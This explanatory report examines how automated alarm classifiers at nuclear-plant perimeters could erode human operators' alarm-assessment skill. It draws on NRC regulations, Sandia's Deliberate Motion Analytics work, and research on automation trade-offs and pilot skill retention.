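# Loss of alarm assessment skill among security operators when classifiers handle most alarms

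## What does an alarm station operator do, and what does a classifier take over?

An alarm station operator at a guarded site decides what set off each alarm and whether it needs a response, and starts the response if it does. Security staff call this decision alarm assessment. The operator works in a control room with video screens and a console that lists alarms from sensors on the fence, the doors and the grounds. At nuclear sites, the cause is nearly always something harmless, such as rain, an animal or an equipment fault, and real attacks are very rare.

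Harmless alarms take up so much of the job that engineers have begun to build classifiers, software that sorts sensor signals into likely intrusions and harmless events and may suppress the harmless ones before anyone sees them. An operator who no longer spends the shift clearing rain alarms has more attention left for real intrusions. But clearing alarms is also how operators practice telling one cause from another, and people tend to lose skills they stop using, which psychologists call skill decay. When the classifier fails or passes on an unusual alarm, the operator has to make a judgment that he or she may have hardly made for months.

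Nobody knows yet how much of their alarm assessment skill operators would lose, or how fast. Researchers have rarely studied alarm operators directly, and most of the evidence on the effects of lost practice comes from pilots, process operators and radiologists. Whether that evidence applies to alarm operators depends on what their task involves and which parts of it the software takes over.

### From the fence to the response

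At an American power reactor, for example, a microwave transmitter sends a beam along the perimeter fence to a receiver as much as 100 meters away. Anything sizable that enters the beam changes the amount of energy reaching the receiver, which then generates an alarm. The cause may be a person or a tumbleweed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees these systems, and its *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), better known as Regulatory Guide 5.44, describes designs that NRC staff will accept. The guide advises sites to divide the perimeter into zones, generally no longer than 100 meters, each with its own alarm, so that the operator can tell which short stretch of fence an alarm came from.

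The guide is advisory. The binding rule on detection and assessment is paragraph (i) of section 73.55 in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cited as 10 CFR 73.55(i). *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, as it stood in July 2026 in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the Code, requires the alarm to sound and display in at least two continuously staffed alarm stations on the site. Engineers call this annunciation. The console must show the alarm's type and location, and the video must appear in both stations simultaneously.

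After an alarm, the operator has to check the camera view before whatever caused the alarm is gone. Under Regulatory Guide 5.44, an intruder running through the cleared strips beside the fence should take longer to leave the camera's view than the operator takes to check the zone. Recorded video makes the check somewhat less urgent, and section 73.55 requires playback of what happened at the perimeter before and after each alarm.

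The operator then decides what kind of alarm it is. *Portable Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements* (Speed, 2019), an analysis of the job from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, lists four possibilities: a planned alarm (someone is testing the sensor), a nuisance alarm, a false alarm or a threat. A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as rain, foliage or a deer, while a false alarm comes from the equipment itself and has no outside cause. In practice, the distinction depends on whether anyone can find the cause. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) defines false alarms as those with no identifiable cause and notes that they may indicate a problem in that segment of the perimeter. The label therefore matters even when there is no intruder, because an operator who blames wind for a failing sensor's alarms leaves that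 sensor in place.

If the alarm looks like a threat, the operator sends officers, tells them exactly where to go and what hazards to expect, and keeps relaying information until a commander in the field takes over. The operator also has work to do when the alarm does not look like a threat, because paragraph (i) requires the site to assess and initiate response to all alarms, keep the operators in both stations informed of how each alarm ended, and record every annunciation with its cause and disposition. Each station must have at least one operator trained and qualified under separate rules, and that person may have no other duties that interfere with the job.

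Whatever the record's purpose, keeping it gives operators regular practice. As long as every alarm reaches the console, an operator has to look at each one and name its cause. The practice is imperfect, since an operator who writes "wind" may never learn whether it was wind, but it happens on every shift without being scheduled.

### The judgment at the center of the job

The most detailed public description of the operator's thinking comes from Sandia's *Human Factors in Security*, in which Speed, Woo and colleagues used goal-directed task analysis. In this method, an analyst reads the procedures and interviews people who have done the job to work out their goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. They found one overall goal, roughly to be the site's eyes, ears and communications center, and under it 10 sub-goals, 12 critical decisions and 63 separate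 pieces of information.

Analysts using this method normally leave out yes-or-no questions, because the answers tend to be straightforward. Speed kept the question of whether an alarm is real, because it turned out to be anything but. The list of things an operator may draw on to answer it is long:

- the type of sensor, its field of detection and how reliable it has been
- wind speed and direction, temperature, rain, snow, the season and the time of day
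- what happened just before and just after, both at the spot and elsewhere on the site
- readings from other sensors that the same weather would not disturb
- the size, shape and speed of whatever is moving
- which nuisance alarms are normal for this site

A new operator could look up much of this, though probably not all of the last item. A manual can mention that deer cross the north side at dusk, but an operator presumably learns what an ordinary evening looks like on that camera by watching ordinary evenings.

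The experts whom Speed and her colleagues interviewed asked above all for the exact location of an alarm and the type of sensor. The analysts concluded that the experts wanted both in order to judge whether the current alarms, taken together in space and time, trace a path from the perimeter to something worth attacking. Weather should set off sensors in random places. An animal should leave a meandering path that is unlikely to head straight for anything critical, while an intruder's path should lead to a target. A single alarm has no path, so the operator relies on the video and knowledge of the site instead.

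The analysis draws on interviews with only two experts, both former Sandia operators. Speed spoke to one of them only once, because most of his experience came from a facility without camera assessment. When she asked them to rate 85 items of information by importance on a five-point scale, one put 78 in the top two grades and the other put 55 there. Asked for their top 15, they agreed on six. One ranked the context of an alarm in time and space near the top, while the other preferred the sensor type and its detection field. Two competent people may well reach the same answer by different routes. If so, alarm assessment involves several skills, and a lack of practice would not necessarily weaken them all equally. The analysis also doesn't measure how often operators can tell a deer from a person, or scattered alarms from alarms that form a path, so a site couldn't use it as a baseline to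 check whether its operators had declined.

### How Deliberate Motion Analytics works

Sandia has also worked with Management Sciences Inc. to develop software that makes much the same judgment. Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) combines the output of several sensors and declares an alarm only when something moves like an intruder trying to get in. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) includes a radar screen from a brief, light rain shower, with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one. Russell considers it unrealistic to expect an operator to find the real one.

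When a site raises the sensitivity of ordinary sensors to catch a stealthy intruder, rain sets off more alarms. DMA keeps the sensitivity high and sorts the detections afterwards. Radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and thermal cameras with video analytics each produce a stream of raw hits, most of them noise. The software joins hits that belong together in place and time into tracks, then examines each track's position, direction and speed. It raises an alarm when a track shows deliberate motion toward the secure side. Scattered hits from rain or waving grass don't form such a track, so they don't trigger an alarm.

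The software combines standard mathematical tools. Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, lists Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking, which keeps several explanations of the same hits open until later data favor one. The software also chooses when to require agreement between sensors and when to accept a detection from only one.

In the newest results, which Sandia presented in April 2026, testers tried to cross a detection area outside the fence by walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and belly-crawling. The system caught all 35 attempts of each kind. Russell reports this as a 92% probability of detection at 95% confidence, because a system that sometimes misses could still catch 35 in a row. If the system catches each intruder with probability *p*, and the tries are independent and alike, it catches all *n* of them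 with probability *pⁿ*. Setting *pⁿ* = 0.05 gives the lowest *p* that the run has not ruled out at that confidence, which is 0.918 for 35 tries. For 30 tries it is 0.905, so the testing scheme that Horowitz describes under Regulatory Guide 5.44 calls for 30 detections out of 30 to show 90%.

A second series of 576 tests simulated the perimeter of a small reactor. Most tests went straight across the boundary, and the rest were at corners or on a diagonal. Russell states that both series exceeded the Department of Energy's perimeter requirements. In a third series, of 95 drone flights, the team combined data from each of three radars with data from a passive radio detector. Nuisance alarms fell from 509 a day to 4 for one radar, from 60 to 2 for another and from 33 to 2 for the last, and detection improved for all three.

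These are strong results for detection. The evidence on nuisance alarms is thinner, at least on the ground, where the team collected data outside the fence for 28 hours. That is too short to include a winter, a migration or a week of storms. Regulatory Guide 5.44 recommends a full year of data after a site installs a new system, because nuisance rates depend so heavily on the location. Sandia has also run pilot deployments at the Monticello, Waterford and Donald C. Cook nuclear plants, so the experience is wider than one test field. (Sandia's counts of nuisance alarms include every alarm without an intruder behind it, and therefore false alarms too.)

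Horowitz, who analyzed the regulations for Sandia, concludes that a nuclear plant could use DMA for detection and assessment under section 73.55, given performance testing and a number of exemptions or approved alternatives. One obstacle is that the guide uses zones of 100 meters, while DMA's developers designed it to monitor all directions at once. Horowitz considers it highly likely that this mismatch will affect the NRC's acceptance, though the zones are not a legal requirement. After a briefing in July 2024, the NRC also asked for a vulnerability assessment. Russell's April 2026 schedule had that assessment finishing in June 2026 and commercialization finishing in September 2028.

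The NRC's guidance is changing slowly. Its *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* says Regulatory Guide 5.44 is technically out of date and leaves out new technologies. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2023) offered a replacement for comment, but its *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, a list of guides last updated in September 2026, still gives the 1997 version as current.

In June, the NRC (2026) proposed rewriting much of section 73.55. Among other changes, the proposal would drop the required clear strips along the fence and let plants choose their own surveillance and lighting technology, as long as they can detect and assess at all times. The commission argues that modern systems match or exceed what the old requirements achieved, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) describes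 a plan to save reactor owners money that would weaken protection. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had finalized a different rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order behind both rules. If the security rule passes in its present form, it would remove the need for at least one of the exemptions on Horowitz's list, the one for the clear strips, and make systems like DMA easier to adopt.

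### Before the console or after it

A classifier's position in the alarm system affects the operator's skill more than its accuracy does. DMA filters detections before they reach the operator's console. When it finds a threatening track, it closes a switch, as an ordinary sensor would, and the existing alarm system announces the alarm while a camera turns to the spot. When it finds none, it sends no alarm, so the operator saw an empty alarm list despite the hundred hits from the rain.

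In 2018, Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues proposed a milder version in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*. Their software analyzes the video leading up to an alarm before any person sees it. If it classifies the alarm as nuisance or false with high confidence, it logs the event without displaying it. If it is less sure, it sends the operator a warning with its best guess, and the operator checks it. If it classifies the alarm as an intrusion with high confidence, the alarm goes straight to the operator. On test footage of a fence line, their best model distinguished people from background about 93% of the time, but that figure is too old to show what video classifiers can do now.

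The three-way split leaves the operator with the doubtful cases, each of which is probably better practice than another routine alarm from a wet fence. But each case reaches the operator with the classifier's answer already attached. The operator's corrections are also used to retrain the classifier, so a decline in the operator's judgment could eventually make the classifier less accurate.

Other designs sort alarms that the operator still sees. Sandia National Laboratories' *Central alarm station interface for situation awareness*, a patent application from October 2019, describes software that displays the alarms, searches them for patterns in place and time, and assigns a threat confidence to those that appear genuine. Speed proposed a simpler design in which one operator marks each alarm KEEP or DEFER. Kept alarms go to a second operator, who builds the overall picture, and deferred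 ones wait in a queue until someone has time to enter their cause.

Her reason was a small experiment in which the lead developer of the console played operator while an engineer tripped sensors about every five seconds. He had to acknowledge each alarm and pick its cause from a series of menus, and he rapidly fell behind. During an attack, an operator in that position would be working through menus while the intruders moved through the site. The present arrangement is therefore flawed even without classifiers. Speed and her colleagues also argue, partly from an experiment on rare targets, that making operators clear every alarm may itself harm detection.

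Operators have much more opportunity to practice assessing alarms when the classifier sorts them on the display than when it filters them out before they reach the console. With a sorting display, an operator can still look at an alarm labelled as rain, form an opinion and compare it with the software's, though busy operators may not. With a filter, the operator never sees the alarm and so can't notice if it doesn't look like rain.

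Filtering alarms before annunciation may also remove the legal duty to look at them. Paragraph (i) requires a record of every annunciation and its cause. A filtered alarm is never annunciated, so on a plain reading a plant could fully comply with the record-keeping rule while its operators classify almost nothing. This is an inference from the text, and the NRC's vocabulary gives it some reason to take another view. Horowitz points out that the Department of Energy uses "detection" for sensing and assessment combined, while the NRC keeps detection and assessment separate. In the NRC's terms, software that discards a rain alarm has arguably done part of the assessment, and Horowitz's list of possible exemptions includes the use of DMA for assessment.

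The upstream filter takes over most of the first sub-goal in Sandia's analysis, determining the cause of each alarm. It makes the judgment about paths and filters out alarms caused by weather. The operator still handles dispatching and communication, and takes a final look at whatever the software passes. A working filter also changes the purpose of that look. The operator used to work out which of many harmless things had caused an alarm, but now nearly every alarm on the screen is one the software has implicitly classified as a person.

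### How much practice disappears

A rough count shows the scale. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no actual site.

Regulatory Guide 5.44 sets a design goal of no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. A perimeter of 30 zones, about three kilometers at 100 meters each, could produce up to 60 alarms a day, or 30 per 12-hour shift, and still meet the goal. Suppose the site installs a filter that passes 5% of them, and that an operator works 180 shifts a year.

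| Illustrative site with 30 zones | No filter | Filter passes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 60 | 3 |
| Alarms per 12-hour shift | 30 | 1.5 |
| Alarms per operator per year | 5,400 | 270 |

If alarms arrive at random and average 1.5 per shift, more than one shift in five would have none. The last row somewhat overstates each operator's practice, since it credits one person with every alarm on the shift. Two stations receive each alarm, and if their operators take turns assessing, each gets half the practice shown.

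The 5% is a guess, but it falls within the range from Sandia's drone tests, where the fused systems passed roughly 1% to 6% of the nuisance alarms that the radars had produced alone. Detecting drones is a different problem from detecting people on foot, so this shows only that the guess is not absurd. The figure of 60 alarms is less certain because it comes from a design goal, and a real site may have far fewer in calm weather and far more in a storm.

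The average also doesn't show which alarms disappear. Suppose the 60 consist of 30 false alarms from faulty sensors, 20 alarms from weather and foliage, and 10 from animals, and that the three remaining alarms are all from animals because those are the hardest for the software to dismiss. The operator then keeps 30% of the old practice with animals and none with weather or faulty sensors, though the total is still 5%. Bursts of alarms would also disappear, and they are the operator's only chance to judge whether a set of alarms is scattered or forms a path.

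Test alarms would still reach the operator. Under the main testing scheme that Horowitz describes, a site tests every zone once a week, which for 30 zones means about four planned alarms a day. On the illustrative site, test alarms would therefore outnumber all the others that reach the console. They show the operator what a person at the fence looks like on camera. But an operator who has had notice of the test already knows what caused the alarm, so does not have to do the hard part of the job, which is deciding that.

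## When operators fail to take over well, is it lost skill or lost awareness?

An operator who dismisses a real intruder as a deer may have forgotten how to tell them apart. The operator may also have been looking at another screen when the intruder crossed the fence, accepted a classifier's "animal" label without checking it, or not known that the next zone had alarmed two minutes earlier. The log entry could be the same in each case. More practice at telling deer from people would help in the first case but would probably do little in the others.

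Psychologists call poor performance when people take over a task from automation the out-of-the-loop problem. They usually attribute it to a loss of either skill or situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow.

### The rare, hard cases

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, contains both explanations. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't think how to automate, along with monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but automation has removed the routine work that used to provide practice.

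Bainbridge expected several problems at that point. Hand control gets clumsy without use, so a formerly skilled operator who has only been watching may overshoot and correct like a beginner. Knowledge also gets harder to retrieve the less often people use it, as with a school subject they once passed an exam in. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in quickly can't do that. She also cites vigilance experiments as showing that nobody can effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

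This argument relies on other people's findings, and it is weakest on skill decay itself. The process-control studies she cites compare inexperienced operators with experienced ones, rather than testing the same operators before and after a long layoff. Her most specific claims also concern the timing of control movements, which plays very little part in alarm assessment.

Her remarks about alarms apply better here. She points out that when alarms are frequent throughout the day, operators get a lot of experience thinking about the process as part of their normal work. A classifier that filters alarms before they reach the operator removes that experience. She also doubts that keeping a log forces anyone to pay attention, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." The federal requirement to record the cause of every alarm has the same weakness, because an operator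 can pick "animal" from a menu without thinking about it.

### Takeovers in the laboratory

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk from 2000, Mica Endsley, an engineer who has written widely on situation awareness, listed loss of skills under the out-of-the-loop problem and, separately, loss of situation awareness. She attributed the loss of awareness to poor monitoring, changed feedback and passive processing. One of her examples is a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its crew had entered a one-letter code that the flight computer matched to the wrong beacon, and the aircraft turned off course. The pilots needed more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened, while the aircraft kept descending. Endsley describes them as highly experienced, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the delay.

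She and a colleague had tested the awareness explanation in 1995, in an experiment where an expert system (software that gives advice in place of a human specialist) helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People made decisions more slowly after the failure, and slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. How much control people had kept while the system was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a computer choose a route can follow along without working out what the information means, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves.

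A laboratory experiment of this kind can't show skill decay, because decay needs a retention interval, the time between last practicing a skill and being tested on it. Participants learn the task, use the automation for a while and take over again before they can forget much. If they do badly, the cause is probably something that changed during the session.

The timings are clearest in a later experiment by David Kaber and Endsley. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* describes 30 university students eliminating colored boxes moving toward the center of a screen. Each trial lasted 10 minutes. In the failure trials, the automation stopped at three random moments and the student worked by hand for one minute. In other trials, the experimenters froze the simulation and asked the student about its current state.

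The experiment compared ten levels of automation, ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. Each level divides four functions between person and computer: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Students recovered best when they had helped carry out the selected options. They recovered worst at two levels that let them queue up targets in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were thinking about future targets and neglecting the current situation.

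Students understood the state of the task better when they did not have to select options alone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the full report, also found lower workload when the computer helped with or took over selection. But at one of the ten levels, called Automated Decision Making, students understood the task better and still recovered slowly. Good awareness therefore doesn't guarantee a quick takeover, since a person may understand the situation well and still have their attention elsewhere when the automation stops.

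### Skill intact, judgment fooled

Trusting an automated aid can also lead people to misjudge something they are able to judge correctly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to diagnose and manage faults in the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. All the students first worked by hand for 40 minutes. Three groups of 14 then had an automated aid for three more 40-minute blocks, while a fourth group continued without one. One version of the aid only named the fault, another also recommended what to do, and the most automated version also carried out its plan once the student had confirmed it. In the last block, everyone worked by hand again.

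Near the end of the aided blocks, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The experimenters had told the aided groups that the aid was not perfect and warned them to check it.

Yet when the experimenters took the aid away in the next block, the aided groups showed no significant drop in correct diagnoses from their first block, and they were faster. After two hours of help they could still diagnose faults, but many had not done so when the aid supplied an answer. Skill at managing the faults improved in the groups whose aid had left the actions to them, but got slightly worse in the group whose aid had carried them out.

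The computer logged which readings each student opened. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to recognize the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Similarly, a log can show that an alarm station operator replayed the video before accepting the label "animal", but not whether the operator assessed what was on it.

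### Does more automation make takeover worse?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while the automation works but make it worse when the automation fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis. Three of its authors, including Wickens and Onnasch, later defended it in a reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

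The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs of conditions ranked in the same order on both lists minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so it runs from +1 to −1. Routine performance tended to improve as automation rose, with an average tau of +0.51. Performance after a complete breakdown, which nine of the experiments measured, tended to get worse (−0.34), as did situation awareness (−0.29).

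The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where automation went beyond analyzing information and began to choose actions, with an average of −0.90 for takeover performance. If that held for alarm stations, it would be a reason to prefer a classifier that labels alarms (analysis) over one that suppresses them (action). But only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured takeover performance, and in one of them, the life-support experiment, the decline was slight. The method counts any statistically significant difference as a full step in rank, however small it is, so −0.90 reflects a consistent direction but is a poor measure of size. In the life-support experiment, the aid that only named the fault also misled people about as often as the aids that did more. Naming the cause is most of an alarm station operator's job, so a label alone may be enough to cause trouble.

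Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off holds for professionals. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. Of those four, only a study of air traffic controllers had measured takeover after a breakdown, and it found no relationship with the degree of automation.

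Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and their performance during failures did not get worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment didn't test a failure of the automation. The crews used a computer system that helped them run test procedures, and it kept working when a valve failed to close. A good system of this kind may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the measure of awareness tested whether crews knew which plant readings were important, not what those readings were at the time. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small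 to detect a difference, and the crews reported more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues call the question open for complex workplaces.

The objection about the valve matters for alarm stations because both situations occur there. A working filter that passes a real intruder to the operator resembles the nuclear experiment, where automation helped people handle trouble elsewhere. A filter that breaks down in a rainstorm and sends every alarm to the console is what the lumberjack effect describes. The nuclear crews' results give some reason for optimism about the working filter, though running a procedure is a different task from judging a blurred shape on video. For the breakdown, the evidence comes mostly from students and suggests that operators would do worse, though how much worse is unclear.

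Neither side's data show whether skill decays over months, so even if the lumberjack effect is real, a site can't infer from it whether its operators are losing their skill.

### Four reasons for a missed intrusion

Kaber and Endsley list four consequences of taking people out of the loop: vigilance failures, overtrust, lost situation awareness and skill decay. Each has a counterpart in the alarm station, and they differ in how quickly they develop and which remedies help. The table applies the laboratory findings to an alarm station, where nobody has yet measured these effects.

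| Why the operator missed the intrusion | How it develops | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Was not attending | Within about half an hour of uneventful watching | Audible alarms, breaks, a change of task |
| Trusted the filter | Over a run of correct results, possibly within hours | Seeing the filter fail during training |
| Lacked the current picture | As soon as the operator stops following events | Time to catch up, a briefing, a display of recent alarms |
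| Could no longer read the pattern | Over a long period without practice | Practice with feedback |

Inattention is a smaller problem for alarms that reach the console, because each one makes a sound. When the filter suppresses an alarm from a real intruder, there is no sound, so even a skilled operator will miss the intruder unless they happen to be watching that camera. Staying attentive through a long, uneventful watch is hard for anyone, and airline pilots' minds also wander when the automation is flying.

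Trust is difficult to adjust because operators should trust a good filter most of the time. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail affected people more strongly than a run of correct results, and they cite earlier experiments in which people who had seen failures in training relied on the aid less. But Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will then stop trusting it. Showing operators the filter's real mistakes in training, and telling them how common those mistakes are, would reduce that danger.

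Knowing the current situation matters most when an operator has to judge several alarms together. An operator who has followed the alarms all evening knows, for example, that gusts have been setting off the north fence since eight o'clock. A colleague who has seen only an empty alarm list, however skilled, needs time or a good display of past alarms to find that out.

### Telling them apart

A site can separate lost skill from the other causes by testing operators in two ways. In a sudden takeover, the classifier stops without notice during a shift and the operator assesses whatever arrives, either in a simulator or with a colleague covering the real alarms. In an unaided test, operators assess events whose causes the testers already know, without seeing the classifier's output. They should be rested, know that a test is under way, and be given the weather and recent alarm history. They must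 not know which events are intrusions, because the test measures how well they can judge that.

Operators who do well in the unaided test and badly in the takeover still have the skill. If they do badly in both, drills are worth considering. With a baseline from before the filter arrived, the comparison also gives a rough size for each part. Let *B* be the share of intrusions that operators recognized at baseline, *U* the share in the unaided test and *T* the share in the sudden takeover. Then

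*B* − *T* = (*B* − *U*) + (*U* − *T*)

where *B* − *U* estimates lost skill and *U* − *T* estimates the combined effect of attention, trust and a missing picture. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the shares are 95%, 90% and 70%. Lost skill would then account for 5 of the 25 points, and a program made up only of recognition drills would leave most of the problem in place.

The tests can separate lost skill from lost awareness reliably only if their events are equally hard and their time limits are the same, since a rusty operator may reach the right answer too slowly to be useful. Operators who expect a test may also call everything an intrusion, so the site has to count false calls as well as misses. Skill and awareness also overlap somewhat. A practiced operator probably regains awareness of the situation faster, so some of what looks like lost awareness may come from lost skill.

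Further variations could separate the causes of *U* − *T*. If a minute's warning removes most of the gap, the problem was probably attention. If operators still do badly after the warning but recover once briefed on the past hour, they did not know what had been happening. To test for overtrust, the site can mislabel some events and compare the results with those for the same events shown without labels, much as the life-support experiment did.

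### The recruit who never had the skill

These calculations don't work for someone hired after the filter was installed, because they have no earlier performance to compare with. Bainbridge anticipated this problem in process plants. She wrote that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She also thought that classroom teaching would not replace them, because people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked.

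On the illustrative site, where the filter passes 5% of alarms, a recruit would need 20 years to see as many alarms as a predecessor saw in one year, and most of them might be of the same few kinds. A refresher is a short practice or test that keeps an existing skill usable. A recruit who has not yet built the skill needs full initial training on a wide range of alarms, with feedback on each answer.

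Recruits can also make a site's records misleading. If experienced operators keep their skill but gradually retire and less skilled recruits replace them, the average score in the unaided test will fall every year although nobody has forgotten anything. A site that tracks only the average might mistake this for skill decay and spend money on refreshers for the people who least need them. The site has to track each operator's scores separately and test recruits against the standard that experienced operators met before the site installed the filter.

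## Which skills have airline pilots lost through automation?

Airline pilots have flown with capable automation for decades, and researchers can test them in simulators that closely copy the cockpit. In these tests, pilots who seldom fly by hand can usually still control the aircraft, though less smoothly than colleagues with more practice. They have more trouble keeping track of a route and working out why an instrument looks wrong. It is harder to show that automation caused these differences.

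### Four months without flying

Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer did the classic experiment on how people forget to fly, first reported in 1960 and published in a journal in 1971. According to Gardlin and Sitterley's review for NASA, *Degradation of Learned Skills* (1972), 26 undergraduates learned to fly a simulated aircraft by its instruments alone. They had four hours of classes, flew the same 50-minute mission either five or ten times, and then took a break of about four months.

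The experimenters marked the steps of each procedure right or wrong, and measured forgetting as

loss = 100 × (*E₁* − *E₀*) / *N*

where *E₀* is the average number of errors on the last training flight, *E₁* is the average on the first flight after the break, and *N* is the number of errors a student could have made. Students with five training flights lost 20.1%, and those with ten lost 16.5%. Both groups lost most on procedures that they carried out when they did not have to control the aircraft at the same time (28.2% and 20.9%).

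Students retained their control skills better. Those who had trained for ten flights came back significantly worse only at holding airspeed, while those who had trained for five were also worse at holding altitude and bank angle. Both groups needed two to four flights to regain their old standard, which is a lot for students who had flown only five. Even the ten-flight group had spent little more than eight hours at the controls, so professional pilots might forget differently.

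Other experiments show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a test in which 15 naval aviators landed on a simulated aircraft carrier. Those who had not flown for a year did only slightly worse than those who were still flying, and a second year away made no difference. In a 1972 experiment on flying a spacecraft into orbit, people's control of the craft got moderately worse after three months without practice, while their performance of procedures was much worse after one month. But in a 1978 experiment, people who had learned an 83-step procedure for a conveyor painting line showed no significant loss after 70 days.

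Gardlin and Sitterley think control tasks and procedures differ largely in how they are organized, not in kind. When an aircraft drifts left, the pilot can see what to do next, but a row of switches may not show the right order. If Gardlin and Sitterley are right, pilots could retain a procedure about as well as steering when its steps follow logically or appear on a screen.

### Sixteen pilots without their usual help

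Unlike Mengelkoch's students, working pilots keep flying. They spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit while automation does much of the flying, and airlines expect them to keep checking it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested what such pilots can still do themselves.

The 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each pilot spent about five hours in a simulator at a NASA research center. A copilot carried out the pilot's requests but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

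To test control of the aircraft, the researchers compared three levels of automation. In one, the autopilot flew the programmed route. In another, pilots flew by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, while an autothrottle managed the engines. In the last, pilots flew from the basic instruments without an autopilot or flight director.

The pilots mostly coped. While arriving on basic instruments, they went off course on one of 48 assignments and missed 5 of 48 altitudes by more than 300 feet. The conditions did not differ significantly until the missed approach, the climb that a pilot makes after giving up on a landing. There, in one of the hand-flown conditions, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of their 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. (The paper's table and text disagree about which condition was which.)

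The researchers tested navigation by taking away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and moves from one leg to the next automatically. Pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead and set up the equipment again at each point on the route. All 16 said they had received considerable training in this method, but none had kept practicing it.

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error, but 15 could still tune a beacon and 15 could fly to one. The serious errors came when pilots did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Four never set the final approach course printed on the chart. Seven (44%) missed the point where a pilot who can't see the runway has to climb away (the missed approach point),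 and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument faults, after disabling the system that normally warns of them. The pilots did not know it was off. In the first, the pilot's own altimeter lagged behind the true altitude. In the second, the pilot's heading indicator was skewed. In the third, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

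| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| False airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Pilots nearly always noticed a fault, but they were less reliable at checking and explaining it. Only 56% diagnosed the skewed heading indicator. All five pilots who did not look at another altimeter strayed from their assigned altitude, compared with seven of the 11 who did.

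The false airspeed caused the most dangerous errors, even though nearly every pilot diagnosed it. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added power. Pilots who had practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on any of the three faults.

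### Wandering minds

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when they flew by hand on basic instruments.

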